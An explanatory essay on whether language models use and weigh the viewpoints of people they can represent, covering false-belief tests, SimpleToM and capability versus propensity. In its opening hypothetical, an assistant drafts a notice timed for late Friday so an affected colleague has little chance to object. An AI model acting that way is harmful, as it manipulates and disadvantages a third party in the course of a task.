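# Whether AI systems use the viewpoints they can represent, and how capability and propensity come apart

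## Representing a viewpoint, using it, and giving it weight

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, can often answer questions about what another person knows, wants or would object to. But a model may not use the answer when it predicts what that person will do, gives advice about them or acts on someone else's behalf. It may also give the person's wishes no weight. Researchers who study these gaps draw on theory of mind from psychology, the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics, and a newer distinction in AI evaluation between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

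Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to draft a notice moving a colleague to a shift that ends at four. The assistant can read the staff file, which notes that the colleague collects her child from school at three. The manager has not mentioned the child, and the colleague is not part of the conversation. Her viewpoint is what she knows, believes, wants or would object to in this situation. We can ask five questions about how the assistant handles it.

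1. Can the assistant say what she would think? If the manager asks whether the new hours suit her, does the answer mention the school run?
2. Can it predict her reaction? She might refuse, propose a swap, or accept and pay a neighbour to fetch the child.
3. Does it write the notice accordingly when nobody has told it to consider her?
4. Does it treat her difficulty as a reason, or only as something to manage?
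5. Does any of this survive a hurried manager?

An assistant that correctly answers a direct question about the school run represents the colleague's viewpoint, in the sense that it has the information and can produce it when asked. But the question also directs the assistant's attention to the colleague and implies that her situation matters. A request for a draft does neither, so if her viewpoint still shapes the draft, the assistant has used it spontaneously.

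An assistant can use the colleague's viewpoint without giving it weight. It could draw on the staff file for an accurate picture of her and write an effective notice that expresses sympathy about childcare, calls the decision final and goes out late on Friday, when she has little chance to object. A different assistant might tell the manager about the three o'clock pickup before drafting anything and ask whether the shift could end earlier. Giving her viewpoint weight means that her difficulty counts in the decision even when considering it does nothing for the manager's purpose. She may still not get her way, since the workplace may have nobody else to cover the hours.

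### Theory of mind

Saying what the colleague thinks and predicting how she will react both use theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others, including ones that differ from one's own. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called such a system of attributions a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the attributions help predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the actor wanted, but they accepted that the experiment alone could not rule out a simpler explanation, that she was completing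 a sequence of events familiar from her own life.

Work with children produced a sharper test. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. A child who answers from her own knowledge says the box. The test depends on the false belief because, if the marble had stayed in the basket, a child who ignored Sally and pointed to the marble would also have been right. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used a puppet play of this kind, devised by Wimmer and Perner, to compare autistic children with other children. According to Leslie (1994), numerous studies have found that children understand the scenario by about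 age four.

Leslie (2000) observes that correctly predicting what Sally will do in the test requires considering her desire for the marble as well as her belief about where it is. If she no longer wanted the marble, she might not look for it at all. Similarly, the office colleague's reaction to the notice depends on factors such as how much she needs the job and whether anyone else could do the school run, as well as on the fact that she fetches a child at three. An assistant could therefore correctly identify what she thinks but still mispredict what she will do.

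*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test stories for language models, distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is answering a question about someone's mental state, from applied theory of mind, which is using the answer to predict or judge that person's behaviour. In one story, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has mould inside. Whether she is aware of the mould is an explicit question. Whether she will pay for the can or report it, and whether paying was reasonable, are applied questions. Questions about whether someone's behaviour is reasonable can easily arise in the shift case. The colleague turns down the new hours, and the manager, who has never read the staff file, asks the assistant whether the colleague is being difficult.

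None of this shows whether an observer who has worked out a person's wishes cares about them. Premack and Woodruff noticed that Sarah's choice of photograph could reflect what she thought the actor would do, what she thought he should do, or what she would like to see him do. To test this, they refilmed the banana problems, replacing the original actor, her favourite trainer, with an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. For each problem they offered her a good outcome and a bad one, usually a mishap such as falling over the box. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the trainer and two out of eight for the other man. In a later round with only the second man's tapes and some control for her liking of particular pictures, she picked a bad outcome in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten matched the problem he was trying to solve.

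Premack and Woodruff interpreted this cautiously. Sarah might have thought the second man less able, and they did not claim that she would have wished him real harm. The evidence was also thin, coming from one animal and a few dozen trials. But the experiment raised a possibility familiar from human life, that theory of mind can be used to harm people as well as help them. A confidence trickster needs an accurate idea of what his victim believes and wants, but does not wish the victim well.

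### Competence and performance

A poor draft from the assistant could have many causes, and Chomsky's (1965) distinction between competence and performance helps to sort some of them. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the actual use of it in concrete situations. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Similarly, listeners who know the grammar can still fail to follow a long sentence with several nested clauses, because it overloads their memory. A monolingual English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

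Developmental psychologists adopted the distinction because infants show so little of what they know. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. On Firestone's reading, the infants already knew about gravity, and poor control of their hands had hidden that knowledge. However, removing an obstacle does not always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

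Performance and competence can differ in either direction. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who cheats and passes with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. Some readers will object that saying a system "knows" something already treats it as a person, so Millière and Rathkopf define the distinction without that word. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

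An office assistant can resemble either student. One that puts a line about family commitments into every notice will seem considerate when it writes to the colleague, but it would write the same line to someone with no family. Another might be able to see the problem but produce a bare notice because the drafting tool cuts its output off after two sentences. Someone who judges by a single draft will get both assistants wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes that the distinction guards against. The first is anthropomorphism, which means reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too readily. The second is what the primatologist Frans de Waal named anthropodenial, which means dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human form.

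### What training contributes

The assistant's first draft, written with no special instructions, also depends on how its developers trained it. They first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that such a model can count as a model of linguistic performance in Chomsky's sense, because the training text is what people actually wrote. Human writing is full of people working out what others think, so the model has many chances to learn that pattern. It also contains many routine notices that give only a name, a date and the new hours. A request for a shift notice resembles the opening of such a notice.

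Further training turns a system that continues text into one that responds to requests. Developers commonly show human raters several answers to the same request, record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Millière and Rathkopf describe a further stage for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. This stage typically combines curated examples of step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here, the model earns rewards on problems whose answers a program can check.

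The colleague does not judge the draft in either kind of training. A rater reads it from roughly the manager's position and may never learn that the staff file mentioned a child. An automatic check can confirm that the notice has the right name and hours, but anything it doesn't check has no direct effect on the reward. Trained models still won't necessarily neglect absent people, because raters may well prefer considerate drafts, and developers can write consideration for third parties into the standards that raters apply. Finding out what a given model does by default requires testing it.

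### Capability and propensity

Now suppose the assistant has the file, enough room to write and enough time to reason, and answers perfectly when the manager asks about the school run. It still drafts the bare notice. The assistant could have taken the colleague into account but did not do so unprompted. The distinction between competence and performance is of little help here, since there is no slip or obstacle to explain.

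AI researchers increasingly describe such cases in terms of capability and propensity. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, class both as dispositions, meaning facts about how a system would behave under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A capability is a disposition to succeed, and it varies with how demanding the task is. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it varies with the incentives and cues in the situation. The task becomes more demanding if the file has no note about the child and the assistant must infer the school run from months of requests to leave before three. The incentives change if the manager has already complained twice that the assistant raises too many problems.

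*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That definition is sensible for many purposes, but it takes trying for granted, and the colleague most needs to know whether the assistant will try when the manager has given it no reason to.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give an example close to hers in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks to maximise productivity, but is biased by age or gender when it hands out responsibilities. Its allocations are consistently unfair, or worse than they need be, although it could produce the best ones when age and gender are absent. A test of its allocation skill that left those factors out would not reveal the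 bias.

The distinction matters in practice because a system can pass a test of capability and still fail the people its decisions affect. Those people are often badly placed to report the failure. The manager's satisfaction with the notice is no evidence that it served the colleague, who may learn of the change too late to arrange anything. Mistaking a propensity for a missing capability can also waste effort, because the two need different fixes. A developer who sees the bare notice and concludes that the model cannot reason about other people may spend months teaching it something it can already do. Regulators have also begun to take an interest in propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that suggest considering them.

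The hurried manager is harder to classify because hurry changes more than one thing. Voudouris and colleagues list whether a refusal would seem likely to frustrate the user among the features of a situation that may shift a propensity. They mention the time available for deliberation separately, as something that may define its own kind of disposition. A manager who writes "just send it, I have five minutes" may both show impatience and leave the assistant less time to work through the file. If the assistant then leaves the school run out of the notice, a tester cannot tell from a single trial which change was responsible. To separate the two, the tester would have to shorten the assistant's reasoning while the manager stays patient, then restore the reasoning and make the manager impatient.

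## What counts as representing another person's viewpoint

The office assistant can neglect the colleague's viewpoint only if that viewpoint is available to it. A correct answer about the school run is the obvious evidence of this. Researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is, and their tests apply three increasingly difficult standards.

Correctness is the easiest criterion to meet. If the colleague has not opened her email since Monday and the manager asks whether she has heard about the new hours, the assistant should say she hasn't.

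To be robust, the assistant's answer should also stay the same when the manager rephrases the question and change when the relevant facts change. If the colleague never opened the email but read the announcement on someone else's screen, she knows about the new hours. An assistant that still says she doesn't know is relying on the unopened email instead of tracking what she has learned.

The hardest standard to meet is a coherent causal model, in which beliefs and desires jointly produce actions. An assistant with such a model could predict the colleague's behaviour from her beliefs and desires, and infer them from what she does. Suppose it predicts that she will refuse the shift because she believes nobody else can fetch her child. If she accepts, it should infer that she has found someone, or that she needs the job more than it had assumed.

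### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

The dispute over language models intensified in 2023, when Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. He had tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models on new false-belief stories he had written. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) report in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that an early version of GPT-3 got 40 per cent right, a version further trained to follow instructions got 70 per cent, and GPT-4 got 95 per cent. Seven-year-olds typically score about 90 per cent on false-belief tests, but Kosinski had no human results for his own stories.

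Tomer Ullman replied the same year with eight simple alterations to the stories. A late version of GPT-3 that had scored 90 per cent on the originals failed on them. If the Sally story added that she watched Anne through a window, for example, the right answer would switch from the basket to the box, but a system that had only learned how such stories usually end would still answer "basket". Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Jones and colleagues note that he did not try the alterations on people or on a larger set of stories.

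Later work gave some support to both men. Jones and colleagues gave six psychology tasks to one version of GPT-3 and to human participants. The model scored 74 per cent on false-belief stories, compared with 83 per cent for people. It scored 83 per cent on explaining why characters said things they did not literally mean, close to the human score of 86 per cent.

GPT-3 did much worse at using what a speaker knows to interpret a remark. In one task, a character says "it's cold in here" in a room where the heater is broken. If she knows about the heater, she is probably complaining, and if she doesn't, she may be asking someone to turn it on. People were less likely to interpret the remark as a request when the speaker knew the heater was broken. GPT-3 classed every remark as a request. It therefore scored 50 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the human average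 of 62 per cent. From the accuracy scores alone, someone could have concluded that GPT-3 was roughly as good as people at the task, even though its answers didn't depend on what the speaker knew.

### Why "thinks" can give the answer away

A question about a belief usually contains a word such as "thinks" or "believes", and that word may push a model towards an answer. To test this, several groups have used a set of twelve stories, each in sixteen versions. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David sees her move it in the true-belief versions and is out at the time in the false-belief versions. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or one about where David goes to get it. The researchers then check which place the model rates as the more probable next word.

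The true-belief versions are essential controls. In the Sally test, the false belief reveals when a child answers from her own knowledge of where the marble is. But a model that always named the original location would get every false-belief story right without registering whether David was in the room. The true-belief stories would reveal this shortcut, because the model would get all of them wrong.

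Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the stories to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across the sample, the word "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. They looked most closely at the OLMo 2 family because its training data is public, so they could confirm that the stories were not in it. The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models after they had learned to predict text but before any further training, with sizes in billions of parameters.

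| Story and final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13B model scored very well on false-belief stories worded with "thinks", but it also named the original location in 81 per cent of the true-belief stories with that wording, where that answer is wrong. Whether the character had seen the move therefore made only a 13-point difference. With "goes to get", the model named the original location in 54 per cent of false-belief stories and 10 per cent of true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. The model was therefore tracking what the character had seen to some extent, but the word "thinks" partly hid this.

 

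People also respond to the word "thinks". Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open-weight models with 613 human answers to the same stories. The word pushed people towards the original location about as strongly as it pushed the average model. This is likely because a speaker who says "David thinks the wine is in the garage" often implies that it isn't there, since otherwise she could have said "knows". A reader who infers this is using ordinary evidence about meaning. But whether the character had seen the move affected people far more than it affected any of the models. Only 14 of the 41 models showed a reliable effect of it, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent, against 82.7 per cent for people.

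Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the cue causes the answers. They took the 7B OLMo 2 model after further training and recorded its internal activity on pairs of stories that differed only in the final wording. They called the difference between the two recordings a "think vector". They then added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed a story not used to make the vector. Adding it raised accuracy on false-belief stories without "thinks" and lowered accuracy on the matching true-belief stories. Subtracting it raised accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks". This is good evidence that the model's response to the word helps determine its answers, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues stress that it does not rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs alongside the cue. Neither they nor Trott and colleagues tested closed commercial systems.

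### How false-belief accuracy develops

Developers of some open models publish copies saved at intervals during training, which lets researchers see when an ability appears. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used such copies of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance on the false-belief task at every size. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve, even though it was trained on far more text than the Pythia models. The ability to answer belief questions therefore seems to need both a large enough model and enough training text.

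Late in training, the 13B model suddenly improved on false-belief stories without the word "thinks" and suddenly got worse on true-belief stories with it. A growing tendency to favour the original location in general would explain both changes, so some of the apparent progress may have been a change of bias. Further training on instructions and human preferences improved the model's performance on false-belief stories without "thinks", but it still had trouble with true beliefs.

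Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the 13B model could report the basic facts of each story. Its answers about where the object was at the start and the end improved earlier than its answers about beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking locations. But other answers were inconsistent. When the sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. Its answers about Marta also changed depending on whether David had been in the room, which doesn't affect what she knows. And it could not reliably name the person who first put the object in place. A model can evidently complete a sentence about David's belief correctly without having a consistent account of who did what.

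### Testing GPT-4o for a coherent model

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) test directly for a causal model. They argue that theory of mind counts as a "theory" only if one set of principles links mental states to behaviour. These principles should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply across settings, and give consistent results whether they are used to predict an action or to explain it.

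The first setting, ContainerWorld, is a room with a closed box next to a character called Jason and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had to predict which container Jason would open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

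They compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple rule-based programs. The full program weighed Jason's beliefs and desires against the effort of walking, as a person would, and the others left out one or more of these factors. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full program's best. The test was fairly easy, since the full program chose the box in 85 per cent of cases, but GPT-4o's predictions matched a program that always chose the box less closely, and it sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room.

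MovieWorld has the same logical structure. The character is at a foreign film festival and does not speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking, and genres replace fruit. Every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other, so a general model of how minds produce behaviour should yield matching answers in both.

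GPT-4o's answers matched only in part. Its predictions of actions in the two worlds had a correlation of .48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the action and asking what the character believed or wanted, the correlation was .78 for beliefs, .18 for desires, and .39 when it had to infer both together.

Some of this mismatch may be harmless. Waiting an hour and a half is arguably worse than walking fifty steps, so a sensible observer might predict different actions. And when Jason opens the nearest box, his choice is weak evidence of which fruit he likes, so an observer could reasonably give different answers in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues partly allowed for this in a final test that measured only internal consistency. They took the beliefs or desires that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, whatever they were, and checked whether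 it would predict the same action from them. GPT-4o still fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected of a causal model.

They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. They also describe its predictions and inferences as unrelated, but their evidence shows only that the two fall short of near-perfect agreement. They deliberately did not use human answers as the benchmark for these tests, so it is unclear how consistent people would be.

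Testing a single model is enough to show that success in one setting need not carry over to an equivalent one, so a good score on one test does not justify inferring a general model of minds. It does not establish what language models as a class lack. The researchers ran GPT-4o in November 2024, which predates the reasoning models that now do much better on many tasks. They expect other models to fail in similar ways but accept that this is an open question.

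### People and models in strategy games

Games against an opponent are another way to look for a working model of someone else's mind. They test both literal theory of mind, which is predicting or reporting another's beliefs, and functional theory of mind, which is choosing one's own actions well given those beliefs. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play two such games against computer programs.

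In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A program played the employer, tracking the player's choices and accounting for what the player would expect it to do. When prompted only to choose, a DeepSeek model worked in about 1 per cent of the 150 rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they earned 0.36 and 0.37, while people earned 0.55. When prompted to predict the employer's move first, the two models worked much more often and their earnings rose to 0.50 and 0.56. GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, earned 0.53, about the same as people.

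With the new prompt, only GPT-4.1 predicted its opponent better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were worse, yet both models earned more than before. Their higher earnings therefore don't show that the prompt made them represent their opponent better. Players that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

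The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not model the player, and the most sophisticated anticipated the player's attempts to predict it. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell sharply.

The models had an advantage because they saw a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge the difference in records and say they could not examine the mechanisms inside closed models. Even so, GPT-5 clearly used its opponents' past behaviour to adjust to them, which it could not have done by repeating a stock answer to a familiar story. However, the games do not test GPT-4o's weakest area, working out what someone wants, because an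 opponent in rock-paper-scissors always wants to win.

### From correct answers to represented beliefs

The usual argument from test results to representation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model correctly answers questions about what people believe, including people whose beliefs are false.
2. It could not do this reliably without information about what those people believe.
3. Having that information available to produce answers is what representing a belief consists in.
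4. Therefore, the model represents the belief.

The shortcut objection is to the second premise. A familiar plot or the word "thinks" may be enough to produce the right answer, with no information about the person involved. Ullman's alterations and the true-belief controls support this objection because models fail on them when the shortcut and the person's actual belief lead to different answers.

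One reply is that we should define a capability by the problem it solves, not by how it solves it. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild use different methods, but both can multiply. Jones and colleagues describe a related view that if we accept a test as evidence of an ability in people, we should accept it equally for machines. They add that people may exploit some of the same statistical patterns in the test materials, so a rule that disqualified every shortcut might disqualify people too.

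The reply succeeds against anyone who insists on a humanlike process, but it does less to support the second premise because it leaves open which problem the model has solved. Naming the original location is enough to finish sentences about people who left the room. Keeping track of what people know also requires correct answers about people who stayed and watched, and the 13B model gave those in only 19 per cent of the stories with "thinks". Any fair statement of the problem must therefore include true-belief controls, even for someone with no interest in mechanisms.

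Whether representation also requires a coherent causal model depends on which ability we attribute to the system. Muchovej and colleagues require one because they are asking about theory of mind as a general ability. Representing one person's viewpoint is a more modest ability, and a system may represent some parts of that viewpoint and not others. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were fairly stable between the two worlds, but its inferences about desires were not. An assistant with the same pattern might reliably report what the colleague has been told about her hours but not what she wants.

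## From knowing what someone believes to predicting and judging what they do

The office colleague who has not opened her email since Monday does not know that her hours have changed. She will probably arrive at the old time, and it would be unfair to call her careless. An assistant could correctly report that she doesn't know about the change and still predict that she will follow the new schedule, or agree with an annoyed manager that she should have followed it.

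### How SimpleToM works

Gu and colleagues built SimpleToM to catch mistakes of this kind and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It consists of 1,147 two-sentence stories. The first sentence states an unexpected fact, such as the mould in the can of crisps, and the second shows someone acting without knowing it, as when Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which can push a model towards an answer, so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a sealed can. Each story comes with three questions, each with two possible answers.

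1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid and did not report the mould. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The answer about behaviour depends on the answer about awareness, because the mould can only affect what Mary does if she knows about it. Gu and colleagues regard the judgement as a further step, since judging whether paying was reasonable requires some idea of what a shopper in Mary's position would do, and that depends on what she knows. But the judgement depends less on predicting behaviour than the behaviour answer depends on awareness. The judgement question states what Mary did, so a model could answer it correctly using only the fact that she had no way of knowing about the mould.

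The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked phones and cheating that nobody witnessed. Four language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories. Three human checkers then had to agree that the character would not notice the fact, and would take the expected action only if unaware of it. About a third of the stories passed this check.

### What the models got wrong

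Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest of which was the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of them. Guessing would score 50% in every column, and the margin of error is at most three points either way.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
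| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All seven models almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but they often failed to predict what an unaware person would do. Most were even worse at judging the action. The two best performers, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, reason at length before answering. GPT-5 and o1 do too, but they scored lower, and setting o1 to reason harder raised its scores by less than two points.

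A model that guessed how to judge Mary would be right about half the time. Llama 3.1 405B was right only a tenth of the time, so something in the stories was consistently leading it to the wrong answer. Most likely, it judged Mary as if she knew the hidden fact that the crisps were mouldy. Several small models scored close to 50 per cent on judgement, probably by guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6 per cent, far above the 405B model, but in a third of the stories it predicted the wrong action and then judged the right one to be reasonable.

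One of GPT-4o's written explanations shows the same mistake. In the story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her walking towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help carry the box or keep away and call animal control. Asked to reason step by step, it chose animal control, explaining that the neighbour's main concern would be safety because there was a dangerous snake in the box. When asked directly, it correctly answered that the neighbour didn't know about the snake. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the scores.

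The scores have another possible explanation. Every story contains something unexpected, usually bad, and the right answer always treats the character as unaware of it. A model that condemned any action involving mould or snakes would score very low on judgement without assuming anything about what Mary knew. Similarly, a model that answered "no" to every awareness question would get them all right. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, compared with 62.1 per cent for the 3B version. But it scored only 22.1 per cent on behaviour, so its awareness score looks more like the result of a habit of saying "no" than of understanding the stories.

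True-belief controls, like those in the stories about David and the wine, would help to settle this. Gu and colleagues left them out because a model can answer them correctly from the facts alone. But comparing a version in which Mary has opened the can with one in which she hasn't would show whether the model's answers depend on what she knows.

### Cannot or does not?

A model might fail to predict that Mary will pay because it cannot infer her behaviour from her ignorance, or because it can but doesn't. To find out which, Gu and colleagues gave three of the models various kinds of help. The most informative was a reminder, which put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, directly above the question about behaviour or judgement. The reminder contained no fact about the story that the model had not already supplied.

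They also tried a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, and a request to think step by step. A more specific version of that request also told the model to think carefully about what each person is or is not aware of. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on behaviour, then on judgement.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 67.0 / 24.9 | 58.2 / 10.0 |
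| General instruction | 47.3 / 14.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 | 64.5 / 9.9 |
| Step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 | 57.2 / 35.2 |
| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 96.9 / 84.1 | 89.5 / 25.8 |
| Step by step about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 92.7 / 77.8 | 87.5 / 79.9 |
| Reminder and step by step about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 | 94.9 / 90.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judgement rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent when it was reminded of its own answer. It seems unlikely to have learned how to judge people's actions from seeing that answer again, so it probably already had the ability and was not using it.

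GPT-4o's response to the reminder suggests the opposite. It had just read its own statement that Mary was unaware of the mould, and its judgements were still right only 42.2 per cent of the time. It seems unable to draw the conclusion even when it has the relevant fact.

However, GPT-4o reached 86.7 per cent without the reminder when told to think step by step about what each person was aware of. It still had to work out for itself whether Mary knew about the mould and how that should affect the judgement, so it must have had the ability to do both.

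The difference probably arose because GPT-4o needed both a pointer to the relevant fact and a chance to reason before answering. The reminder pointed it to the fact but made it answer at once, with a single letter. The general request to think step by step let it reason, but as the snake story shows, it could do so without considering what the neighbour knew. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-4o scored only 20.5 per cent on judgement when Gu and colleagues put the advice about awareness in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and still required an immediate answer.

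A model's failure with one kind of help is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Success with help is better evidence that it has the ability, provided the help didn't do the task for it. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, a reminder not only refreshes a model's memory but also indicates that awareness is relevant, just as a direct question about the school run points the assistant to the colleague's situation. The model's next answer may therefore show what it can do, but not what it would have done unprompted.

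A reminder may also change how a model interprets the question. After a question about what Mary knows, "reasonable" more naturally means reasonable given what she knows. Or the reminder might make a model more inclined to approve of people, which would look like progress because approval is always the right answer in SimpleToM. Greater leniency cannot be the whole effect, since the reminder lowered Llama 3.1 8B's judgement score from 54.6 to 27.2 per cent while improving its predictions of behaviour, but it could account for some of Claude's gain. Stories in which the character knows about the problem would again help, because a model that had only become more lenient would start approving of people who knowingly buy mouldy crisps.

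### Reminders, examples and retraining

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied the same "cannot or does not" question in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They compared reminders, worked examples and brief retraining. Just before each test question, the retraining adjusted a small set of added parameters using questions with known answers. Their starting scores for Llama 3.1 8B differ from those of Gu and colleagues, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

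Llama 3.1 8B identified the character's ignorance in 99.4 per cent of the stories but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9 per cent. A reminder alone raised its score on behaviour to 63.2 per cent, retraining alone raised it to 37.1 per cent, and the two together raised it to 69.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reminder, which did not change the model's parameters.

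Worked examples also raised the model's behaviour score, to 66.0 per cent, but its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. This counts against the idea that the model has a single skill of applying beliefs, which the right help can bring out. GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, improved on both when given examples from other kinds of situation, reaching 73.4 per cent on behaviour and 42.2 per cent on judgement.

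Saxena and colleagues interpret such gains cautiously. If a model recovers with help, an ordinary test understates what it can achieve, but a worked example might teach the model something or just reveal which sort of answer tends to be right. Continued failure shows only that the help they tried did not work.

They found a more persistent failure on DynToM, which tests reasoning about how people's mental states change over a series of scenes. Giving the models a table of the correct mental states raised Llama's overall score only from 19.7 to 22.0 per cent, and GPT-oss-20B's from 13.0 to 14.5 per cent. Most questions had seven or eight options, so GPT-oss-20B was doing little better than guessing. These models may lack the ability to reason about how mental states change, although a different kind of help could still show that they have it.

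### Is "reasonable" a fair question?

The judgement question can be read in two ways. Paying for the crisps was reasonable given what Mary knew, but the crisps were a bad purchase that she would regret when she opened the can. A model that answers "not reasonable" might be judging the purchase rather than Mary.

Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, such as asking whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, or offering options like "irresponsible". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B scored no higher than 30 per cent on any of them. The low scores are therefore not due to a quirk of one word, but the ambiguity remains, because "wrong" can also mean either a moral fault or a poor choice.

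Another problem is that the question's wording may imply that Mary knew about the mould. If a question says that a shopper chose to pay for mouldy crisps and not to report them, we may well assume she had noticed the mould, since otherwise she had nothing to report. Some of the models' harsh judgements could come from this implication.

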